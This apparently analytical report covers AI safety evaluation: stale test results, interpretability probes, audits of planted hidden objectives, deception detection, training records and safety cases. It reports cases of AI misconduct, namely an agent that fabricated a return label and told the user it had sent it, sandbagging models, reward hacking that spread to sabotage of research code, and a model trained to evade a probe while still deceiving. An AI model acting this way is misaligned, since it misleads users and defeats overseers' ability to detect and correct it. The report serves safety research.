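Existing rules for developers already allow for test results going out of date. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models are expected to update their safety report on a model when they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined the report's conclusions. Further training, new tools and changed uses can all undermine them. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and large developers must explain how they decide which modifications are substantial. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in deployment, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if they mean that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

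All three leave the developer to decide whether a change is big enough, usually before anyone has tested its effects. Deciding that it isn't amounts to claiming that the old results carry over. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the change in advance. Sycophancy also would not clearly have counted under rules that focus on catastrophic risks.

The rules also apply mainly to the company that makes the model, while other people often build the scaffold. GPT-5.5 became easy to attack inside CACTUS without OpenAI needing to change anything. Rules for the companies that use the models do not necessarily cover this case. Huyut notes that US guidance to banks on managing model risk, revised in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI. If a system learned in use, there would also be no separate update to trigger a new test.

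Lee and colleagues propose a much broader trigger, repeating safety tests whenever the base model, system instructions, available tools or coordinating software changes. This would cover most of the cases above, but a company that edits its prompt every week could not practically run a full suite each time. It could first run a quick comparison of the old and new systems, then run the full suite only if they differ by more than a stated margin. For systems that learn, AIGI similarly suggests limiting how far they may drift from the tested version and automatically retesting them if they exceed that limit.

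Such a trigger depends on the inputs used for the comparison. When Lee and colleagues put plain harmful requests to GPT-6-Luna, none of the five scaffolds made it comply more often, but under the adaptive attack all five made it easier to break. A company that compared only the answers to the plain requests would have seen no reason to test further.

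## Evidence from inside the model

Comparing outputs, whether the requests are plain or hostile, works only if someone supplies the right requests. An evaluator who holds the model's weights can also examine what the model computes between input and output. The cautious and permissive payment agents made the same decision on all 2,000 simulated invoices, but the cautious one checks for an approval and the permissive one for the absence of a refusal. If each network does compute its own rule, their internal computations differ even on invoices where their decisions match. Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only evaluators who watch behavior, so it doesn't rule out telling the agents apart this way.

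A model's weights determine what it would do with any input, but it is hard to work out that behavior from the weights. Researchers mostly work with activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a text.

### Four tools

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. The researcher collects texts labelled, for example, "honest" and "deceptive", records the activation vector $h$ that each one produces, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

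$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A probe takes little computation and can score every reply a model gives, but somebody must decide beforehand what to look for and provide labelled examples of it.

Networks can represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has numbers by overlapping them, which researchers call superposition, so a single number rarely stands for a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns, without labeled data, a large dictionary of features and rebuilds each activation from a few of its entries. People or language models then name the entries by looking at the texts that activate them. Seth and Sankarapu cite several studies in which these dictionaries did worse than linear probes on practical tasks.

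In an intervention, the evaluator changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. They can add a direction, remove it, or copy an activation from one run into another, which is called activation patching. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which removing one direction substantially reduced a model's refusals and adding it increased them. An intervention tests whether a model uses the information that a probe can find in it.

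The evaluator can also run the same text through a model before and after some stage of training and compare the activations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Julian Minder and colleagues gave the differences in activations to an AI agent, which inferred the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

| Tool | Use on the payment agent | What the evaluator needs first |
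|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Check whether the agent registers an approval | Examples labelled "approved" and "not approved" |
| Feature dictionary | List the concepts that are active when it decides to pay | A dictionary trained on this model |
| Intervention | Erase the signal for approval and see whether it still pays | The location of that signal |
| Before-and-after comparison | Look for what changed when it learned to handle invoices | A copy from before that training |

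The company's own invoices would not be enough to train the probe. The scripted supervisor always answered, so every invoice that was not refused was approved, and a probe trained on these invoices could be detecting either approval or the absence of refusal. To separate the two, the evaluator needs requests that nobody answered, and once she has those, she can simply give them to the agent and see what it does.

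Internal evidence is therefore most valuable for situations that an evaluator can describe but cannot stage convincingly, such as a real chance to escape. If she had used other texts to locate the network's signals for approval and refusal, she could erase both to create the missing situation inside the network. However, the network might never reach that edited state in use, so the result would be indirect evidence.

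### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers test these tools by planting a hidden objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on fictional documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide its objective. The model also exploited flaws it had seen only in the documents. In effect, it aimed to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

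Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the objective. Those three had access to the weights and training data, and they used feature dictionaries, prompts designed to expose the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model. Seth and Sankarapu count the result in favor of interpretability, but a text search could also have led to the answer, because the training documents described the flaws in plain English, and no such documents would be written about a goal that arises by accident.

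Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, in copies of one open-weight model, one behavior per copy. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the models not to admit it, which produced 56 models. An AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model through ordinary chat, usually with one additional tool. It then made ten guesses at the behavior and succeeded if any was right.

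| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behavior | Needs the model's activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | No |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied openings | 58.0% | No |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% | No |
| Completing a reply whose first words are fixed, with a helper model | 51.6% | No |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% | Yes |

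The three best tools got the model to write something other than an ordinary reply, where its training to stay silent had less effect, and did not look inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On those models, the average success rate with five such tools was 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by more than three percentage points on average.

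Sometimes the auditor failed to use what the tool found. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The feature dictionary pointed to programming-contest formats, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The dictionary helped in another case, where a model was secretly hostile to AI regulation. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the dictionary. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised that to 14. Two tools without access to the model's internals reached 15.

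At these success rates, a clean audit is also weak evidence that a model has no hidden behavior. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a behavior of this kind. If its audit would find the behavior 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 4.5%. For the hardest models in the benchmark, where tools succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, the chance would fall only to about 8%. Assuming no false alarms is generous, because every model in the benchmark had something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that narrowly planted behaviors may be easier to detect than ones that arise diffusely in training.

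The UK AISI game on deliberate underperformance included honest models, and its auditors used probes in the first stage. They had trained the probes on true and false statements that each model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave strongly raised scores to one of the two underperformers on many different tests, but the auditors went on to clear that model. Taylor and colleagues explain that the auditors could not tell whether the probes were detecting deception, because the probes also responded to double negatives and repeated answer options, two harmless habits that the other side had planted. One honest model's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with too few ordinary conversations.

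Developers now also use internal evidence in their own assessments. Anthropic, for example, suppressed features linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers need to know how often an internal check misses real faults before they treat a clean result as grounds for release.

### Deception probes and false alarms

Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Results on agents carrying out tasks are much weaker. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated apps under pressures such as failing tools or threats of exclusion from future work. A language model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of its actions. One agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own text file under the same name, emailed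 that, and told the user it had sent the label. This run scored higher on task completion than an honest one.

The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, which is close to perfect. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. The table applies the published rates to 100,000 reports, 100 of which are deceptive.

| Probe | False-alarm rate | Deceptive reports caught | Honest reports flagged |
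|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited by Seth and Sankarapu, lower figure | 1% | 95 | 999 |
| AgentDecept, strict threshold | 1% | 19 | 999 |
| AgentDecept, looser threshold | 2% | 57 | 1,998 |

Even the best of these would leave people reviewing ten honest reports for each deceptive one. The AgentDecept probe also did not measure the internal state of the model that lied. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a tenth model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations, so the probe measured how one model processes another's lie.

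Probes can also fail when the data change. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) trained probes on three kinds of deception in Google's Gemma 3 models and tested each probe on the other kinds. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for the largest model. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed factual lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
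|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed factual lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deception in role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on the kind of data it was trained on. On contradicted beliefs, the probe trained on factual lies did much worse than chance, usually scoring honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Changing the style of the text, such as to pirate talk or poetry, reduced the largest model's probes to chance. When Kumar added four styles to the training data, the average AUROC on four other styles rose to 0.983, so the style failure came from narrow training data, not a missing signal. An evaluator can fix this kind of failure if she thinks of the variation beforehand.

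A further check suggests that the probes were detecting something other than lies, possibly the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model had been told to lie but had answered correctly, and the probes flagged these as reliably as the real lies. A model that lies for reasons of its own would not have received such an instruction.

All of this concerns models that have not been trained against the probe. Kumar cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning penalized a model for high probe scores. The scores fell to chance, but the model kept giving deceptive answers.

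### Srivastava's white-box bound

While Srivastava's other bounds limit testers who see only outputs, one theorem in the same paper appears to remove the limit for evaluators who can look inside. The evaluator has a probe that labels each input as a trigger or not. Let $\alpha_1$ be the share of triggers that it flags and $\alpha_0$ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. Srivastava defines the probe's quality as $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect probe. If triggers make up a share $p$ of deployment, the probe flags a share

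$$q = \gamma p + (1 - \alpha_0)$$

of inputs. An evaluator who knows the probe's error rates can solve this for $p$ and combine the result with the model's average loss on each kind of input. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples for estimating the deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of error of at most $\eta$:

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}.$$

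If the probe is right 95% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires about 49,000 samples from deployment and as many from evaluation. The formula no longer includes how rare triggers are in testing.

The evaluator with the probe may also draw inputs from deployment, while the evaluators in the other bounds may not. A tester without a probe who had the same deployment inputs could run the model on them, grade the answers and average the grades. By Hoeffding's inequality, she would need about 740 samples for the same precision. The advantage in this comparison therefore comes entirely from access to deployment inputs.

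The theorem's proof also wrongly drops a factor of $p$ in a step that corrects the loss estimates for the probe's mistakes. Suppose triggers make up 10% of inputs, the model fails on all of them and on nothing else, and the probe is right 90% of the time both on inputs with triggers and on inputs without them. The true risk is 10%, but the paper's formulas converge on about 1.2% however many samples the evaluator collects. The evaluator can correct the estimate by weighting the losses on flagged and unflagged inputs by how common each group is. But if the losses come from deployment inputs, the result is the average loss over all inputs, and the probe has no effect on it.

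A probe can still help when people can't grade the answers, for instance because the harm is invisible in the text or takes an expert to recognize. The evaluator could then run the probe over ungraded traffic, but the estimate would only be as good as the stated error rates. If a probe caught 95% of triggers in validation but only 50% in deployment, the formula would give a trigger share of 5% when the true share was 10%. Srivastava also allows the evaluator to use a stand-in for deployment, such as replayed conversations, but this adds an error that grows with the difference between the stand-in and deployment.

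### The regress objection

A probe is a classifier whose error rates are measured on a finite set of labelled examples, so its score has the same limits as any other held-out score. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, repeatedly found a direction that encoded deception, removed it and searched again. They counted about 20 such directions in a small model and nearly 100 in larger ones. Many different probes could therefore score well on the same examples, which would make a probe underspecified in the same way as the image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues studied.

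Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers also lack examples they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest. Labeling a false statement as strategic deception requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which is what the detector was supposed to find out. Pierucci and colleagues add that labels can only cover distinctions people already have concepts for. A model might act on some other distinction, and a full set of clean probes would miss it. They present this as a possibility to investigate, and it is still unknown whether trained models contain such distinctions.

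Seth and Sankarapu call the regress the strongest objection to their own proposal. They respond by requiring agreement between a probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison of the model before and after training. If the three methods fail for different reasons, they are unlikely to all give a false result. That condition needs checking, because if the same labelled lies are used to train the probe, pick the components to patch and define what to compare, a single labelling mistake can make all three results wrong.

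A fallible internal check can still shift the odds, so the regress doesn't make internal evidence worthless either. After the payment agent's clean test, the odds were 12 to 1 in favor of the cautious policy over the permissive one. Suppose an internal check labels 80% of permissive agents "permissive" but also gives that label to 10% of cautious ones. A "cautious" result would then be 4.5 times as likely from a cautious agent as from a permissive one, and the odds would rise to 54 to 1. The company still has to make the bridge assumption that the check's error rates hold for its own agent, and the evidence from Kumar and Taylor and colleagues shows that this assumption can fail.

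### Whether to require internal evidence before release

After reviewing 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu conclude that internal evidence is needed to show that a model has no hidden objective. They do not think interpretability is mature enough to supply that evidence yet.

They propose a voluntary pilot in which an independent verifier reproduces the developer's three lines of evidence on secured hardware and publishes the outcome either way. The probe would need an AUROC of at least 0.95, which is too weak a requirement by itself. The AgentDecept probe exceeds that threshold but misses four out of five deceptive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and Kumar's probes exceeded it but failed when the style changed. A minimum detection rate at a low false-alarm rate would be a better requirement.

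The pilot is also narrower than the problem that motivates it. It covers only claims that a verifier can check on held-out cases, such as that a model refuses to help with biological weapons in a stated context. The claim that a model has no hidden objective can't be checked this way. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes feasible today on models with up to 70 billion parameters, but secured hardware can't yet handle full patching of the largest models. They say they would change their view if such pilots were no better than good behavioral tests at distinguishing safe models from deceptive ones. Tools without internal access did best in AuditBench, which is early evidence in that direction.

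*The Open-Box Fallacy* (2026) argues that deciding whether to deploy a model does not require understanding its mechanism where people can check its outputs independently, and that such understanding is not enough where nobody monitors the system, answers for it or can withdraw it. Permission should be given for a specific use, just as a surgeon's license depends on training, supervised practice and the possibility of losing it rather than on a theory of how she thinks. The paper cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal representations registered hazards and how well its answers did. On this view, knowing what a model represents is not enough to ensure that it acts accordingly.

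The same gap supports Seth and Sankarapu's position, because it means the activations held information the answers lacked. The two positions mostly apply to different releases. If the bank checks every transfer against a recorded approval, the payment company doesn't need to know its agent's goals, and the second position is right. That position is weaker where harm could be irreversible, because monitoring and withdrawal act only after something has gone wrong. A licensing board can also rely on long experience of how surgeons with good records go on to behave, and nobody has that experience with a new model.

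### Written reasoning as an intermediate case

Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is output, so in one sense it is behavior, but it is closer to the model's computation than the answer is, because the answer can depend on it and users often don't see it. Anyone with access can read it without labels or a dictionary, so it is the most widely used evidence about a model's intent.

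Reading a model's reasoning is much better at revealing bad intent than at ruling it out. If the payment agent writes that it will forge an approval because nobody is checking, the company has found a problem, but it learns less if the agent writes nothing of the kind. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), who put hints into questions and found that reasoning models often used a hint without mentioning it. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study in which probes detected a model's intention to refuse collapsing partway through its reasoning, before it began its answer. A model may also misbehave without any reasoning. The underperformers in the UK AISI game had learned directly to imitate a weaker model, so there was no plan for an auditor to read.

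An evaluator can test whether the written reasoning affects what the model does by editing it, much as she would edit an activation. If the payment agent writes "no approval yet, so I will hold", she can change this to "approval received" and let the agent continue. If it still holds the payment, its decision did not depend on that sentence.

A model's written reasoning also becomes less informative if training teaches the model which thoughts to leave out. A drop in incriminating remarks, like the one OpenAI saw in GPT-6 Astra, could then mean that the model has fewer bad intentions or that it writes fewer of them down. Developers can try to avoid this by never rewarding or penalizing the reasoning itself, though according to Redwood Research, Anthropic has repeatedly broken this rule by accident.

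## Evidence from training history, and safety cases that combine it with tests

Whether a model's written reasoning is useful evidence depends on whether its developer ever rewarded or penalized that reasoning. Tests of the finished model cannot show whether this happened, but the developer's training records might. Those records also cover the examples the model learned from, the actions that earned it reward, and its behavior at earlier checkpoints. Developers can also run controlled studies, training other models in a known way and observing the results. Each kind of evidence supports a different bridge assumption about untested situations.

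| Evidence | For the payment agent | Bridge assumption it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Many training invoices had an absent supervisor, and paying them lost reward | Training did not favor the permissive rule | The agent learned to hold payments only when it sees a "timed out" message |
| Earlier checkpoints | No saved version paid without approval | A bad habit would have shown up earlier | The habit formed late, or only in situations that nobody logged |
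| Controlled studies | Smaller agents with the same training all hold the payment | Training of this kind usually works | The larger agent learned something different |

The online guide *Safety Cases* describes an argument from incentives, which uses the training process to show that a system pursues the intended goal. It notes that the argument must address goal misgeneralization and changed conditions. In CoinRun, the agent was rewarded exactly as intended but still learned to run to the right. Anyone inspecting the training levels could have noticed that the coin was always at the right-hand end. Training records are often better evidence of which goals the data failed to separate than of which one the model learned, and testers can then vary the conditions that would distinguish those goals.

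Nobody can read all of the training data for a large model. If one exercise in 1,000 rewards cheating, a run with a million exercises contains 1,000 that do, but a reviewer who reads 300 exercises at random has a 74% chance of seeing none of them.

Controlled studies are good at tracing causes. Suppose the company suspects that one batch of old invoices taught its agent a bad habit. It trains ten copies with the batch and ten without, and finds the habit in six of the first group and none of the second. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 200, so the batch very probably caused the habit. But the ten copies trained without the batch show only that such training produces the habit less than 26% of the time, with 95% confidence. To get that figure below 1%, a developer would need about 300 copies, all free of the habit.

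### An experiment on rewarded cheating

In a controlled study of this kind published in 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model knowledge of ways to cheat on programming tasks, through documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on exercises from Anthropic's training runs that they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the program early with the signal for success, so the tests never ran.

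The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same point in training its scores on tests for other kinds of misconduct rose sharply, although the exercises had not rewarded that conduct. When it worked as a coding agent on the study's own research code, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The team then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. In another version, the team told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable. That model cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misconduct was 75% to 90% lower.

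An auditor who measured only cheating could not have told these two models apart, and one who ran only chat tests might have cleared the first. Both would have found warning signs in the training record. If a developer rewarded cheating and then gave safety training only in chats, a clean chat result is poor evidence of how the model behaves as an agent. The reverse inference, from a clean reward record to good behavior, is weaker. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their models knowledge of how to cheat and chose exploitable exercises, and UK AISI's later experiments with open models found the link between cheating and wider misconduct inconsistent. A clean reward record therefore makes one known route to misconduct less likely but does not rule out others.

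### Who gets to see the records

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This evidence applies to the larger run only if that run develops as the smaller ones did. One reason to doubt that it will is that OpenAI's model for long tasks failed in ways that tests on shorter tasks had missed.

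Outsiders have seldom been able to check such evidence. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for a first round of embedded assessments. As thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward it.
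- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the second claim rests on the kind of testing that system cards mostly report. For the first, Apollo will see selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of changes to training. METR will separately examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including its checkpoints and transcripts.

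OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi and three former OpenAI safety researchers object that this arrangement falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The objection matters most for the claim about training, because the data Apollo was not given could contain an incentive to subvert.

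### What a proof can cover

A proof covers every input of the kind it describes, including those that nobody has tried. Engineers can prove facts about small neural networks as well as ordinary software, such as that the bank's program never releases a transfer without a matching entry in its approval log. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 hidden units. Each unit can be active or inactive, so a naive proof would have to consider up to $2^{300}$ combinations, but their method avoided most of them. A frontier model is vastly larger. Its users also write in ordinary language, and a proof that its answers are harmless would need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, which nobody has.

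Developers can avoid part of this problem by proving facts about a model's outputs. If a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, a small checking program can verify the proof, regardless of the model's goals. This works only for outputs whose specification people can write down.

David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious framework, called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts:

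1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on probability, that people can check and that shows the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the payment agent, the specification might be "no money leaves without a logged approval", and the world model might include the bank's software and the rule that only supervisors can write to the log. The proof would not cover a clerk who logs an approval with a supervisor's stolen password. The company would then lose money even though the specification holds, because the world model wrongly assumes that only supervisors can write to the log.

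The guarantee is still useful despite this objection, because it rests on a written list of assumptions about passwords and logs, which people can inspect more easily than a neural network. The list becomes much longer for a general assistant that talks to millions of people. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and asks instead for a clear, checkable argument, ideally one that bounds the probability of catastrophe.

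### Bengio's bound on harm

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that could serve as a guardrail, a program that blocks actions that might be too harmful. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world. Each theory $\tau$ starts with a prior probability and gains or loses probability as data arrive. Suppose the true theory, $\tau^*$, is on the list with prior probability at least $w$. The guardrail never identifies the true theory, but that theory's probability is unlikely to fall far below its prior.

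The reason is that $1/P(\tau^* \mid \text{data})$ cannot rise on average when $\tau^*$ generates the data. An inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville then limits how far it is ever likely to climb. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's probability stays above $\delta w$ forever. In a simplified form, the bound is therefore

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau:\;P(\tau \mid \text{data})\,>\,\delta w} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau).$$

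The guardrail acts on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Unlike Hoeffding's inequality, the bound doesn't require independent data.

After the payment agent's clean test, the cautious theory had a probability of 92% and the permissive one 8%, up from 5%. With $w = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the cutoff is 0.25%, and both theories are above it. If the permissive theory is true, an invoice left with an absent supervisor will certainly go out unapproved. The guardrail therefore puts the risk at up to 100% and blocks the payment, whereas averaging over the two theories would give a risk of 8%. The bound thus handles underdetermination by using the worst case among the theories above the cutoff, even when another theory is likelier. The drawback is that the guardrail also blocks a cautious agent from any action that would cause harm if the agent were permissive, and more tests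 with supervisors who always answer would never change that.

The bound fails if the true theory is not on the list. If the agent pays whenever the approval page loads slowly, and no theory on the list covers slow pages, the inequality guarantees nothing. The forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the guarantee is circular, because checking that the list contains the truth amounts to checking that the world model is adequate, which was the original problem. That seems right for a general assistant, but it is too strong for a narrow system, where people can list the ways an approval might go wrong and keep adding to the list. The note also points out that the proof needs a countable list of theories, and that Bengio and colleagues leave open how to define harm as a yes-or-no outcome when the system works in natural language.

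### Joining claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence with test results. UK AISI defines it as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment, and Anthropic adopts this definition. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

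A safety case divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly, and it explains why the smaller claims together imply the larger one. A reader can then see which evidence supports each step and what happens to the conclusion if a step fails.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a machine-readable safety case. A cryptographic fingerprint ties each claim to one exact file, and the claim records the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the test conditions, so software can block a release when a claim no longer applies. The rules for combining claims need as much scrutiny as the claims themselves. One suggested rule gives a pair of voting models the robustness score of the weaker model, so scores of 0.8 and 0.6 yield 0.6. But if the two models never fail on the same input, and the pair fails whenever either one fails, the true score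 is 0.4.

### A short safety case for the payment agent

The company wants to claim that, over the next three months, the agent will send at most one unapproved payment per 20,000 large invoices.

| Step | Claim | Support | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | When a supervisor answers, the agent tries to pay without approval on under 0.15% of invoices | 3,000 simulated invoices without a failure | Test |
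| 2 | The same holds when nobody answers, which happens for one invoice in 200 | 3,000 more without a failure, and past logs | Test, other evidence |
| 3 | The agent treats real invoices as it treated the simulated ones | Replays of past invoices look normal | Assumption |
| 4 | Under 0.15% of real invoices involve a situation that the tests left out | Staff read 3,000 past invoices, chosen at random, and found none | Other evidence |
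| 5 | The bank's software stops all but 1.5% of unapproved transfers | Engineers sent 300, and it blocked them all | Test of the software |
| 6 | The agent's attempts are no better at getting past the software than the engineers' were | It cannot read the software or write to the log, and its training never rewarded getting past a check | Other evidence, assumption |
| 7 | The next three months resemble the last, and nobody changes the agent | Staff log every change and count unanswered requests weekly | Assumption |

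The bounds in steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 each hold with 98.75% confidence, so together they hold with at least 95% confidence. For situations the tests left out, the worst-case assumption is that the agent always tries to pay. The agent then attempts payment on at most about 0.3% of invoices. The bank lets through at most 1.5% of those attempts, so at most about 0.0045% of invoices, or one in 22,000, lead to a payment.

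At 10,000 large invoices a month, this means less than one bad payment every two months. If step 6 is false, and the agent finds exactly the transfers that the software misses, the limit rises to about 30 a month. If step 3 is false instead, and the agent behaves quite differently with real invoices, the bank's software still limits bad payments to about 150 a month. If both are false, the case provides no limit. A reader who saw only the 6,000 clean tests would not know how heavily the result depends on these two steps, which the tests don't address.

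Barnett and Thiergart propose a rule under which the company would publish these steps with its reasons, except where that would help attackers, and outside experts would review them. If an assumption lacks justification, they say, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond the specific tests. They would still run the tests, because a failure is informative whether or not the assumptions are justified. High-risk development could continue only if the assumptions held "with very high probability", which they don't quantify. Since they think several assumptions about autonomous systems cannot currently be justified, the rule would stop much of the work at the frontier. The payment company could more easily fix its problem by making a smaller claim.

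### Safety cases for training runs

A developer may need a safety case before a model is finished, since the model can do harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

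The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers should use AI agents and people to find exercises that reward cheating. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, and that developers should set limits on how much test recognition they will accept before blocking a run. Researchers should trace the cause of any serious behavioral failure by resampling or by ablation, which removes one element of the training to see whether the failure disappears.

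In the review process that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a different staff member looks for holes in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent. The training team must answer it. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

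The dissent is a sensible defense against a team talking itself into its own conclusion, although the dissenter works for the same company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wants attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. He doubts that all the measures together would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

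A case for a training run must also cover a model that does not exist yet, so it needs assumptions that a test of a finished model doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart list several. Warning signs must appear before the dangerous ability does, the gap between them must be long enough to act on, and evaluators must track everything that drives progress, including better data and algorithms as well as computing power. If a developer tests each time training compute quadruples, but the dangerous ability follows its warning sign after a doubling, both may appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting how long this gap will be. A good record of forecasts would help, but there may be too few generations of models to build one.

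In December 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. OpenAI favors setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Something close to a held-out score would then help determine when a safety case is due, but not whether it succeeds. Perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

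### Asking less of the tests

A developer can also change the deployment so that the tests have less to prove. Roughly,

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{uses before someone intervenes} \times \text{harm per failure}.$$

Tests before release bear mainly on the first factor. Staged release and monitoring reduce the second, and limits on access reduce the third. Suppose a developer can tolerate one expected failure. If the model will be used a million times before anyone could step in, the developer must show that the failure rate is below one in a million, which takes three million tests without a failure. If the developer stops to review after 1,000 uses, 3,000 tests without a failure are enough for that stage.

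The first stage then provides evidence from real use. A clean record there is informative as long as later users resemble the first ones, whether or not the tests resembled deployment. It still supports only a limited expansion. After 1,000 clean uses, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, so a second stage of 10,000 uses could still bring about 30 failures. Staging also fails if nobody notices the failures, if the first one is irreversible, or if the model misbehaves only when it has a larger opportunity.

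OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies this to three stages, with a safety review before each move. During training, when evidence of alignment is weakest, the company relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. Employees then use the model for practical work, and outside customers get access last. As access widens, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Behavioral tests must therefore provide stronger evidence at each stage, and a result that justified use in a sandbox may be too weak for a general release. The limits on access need testing too, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out.

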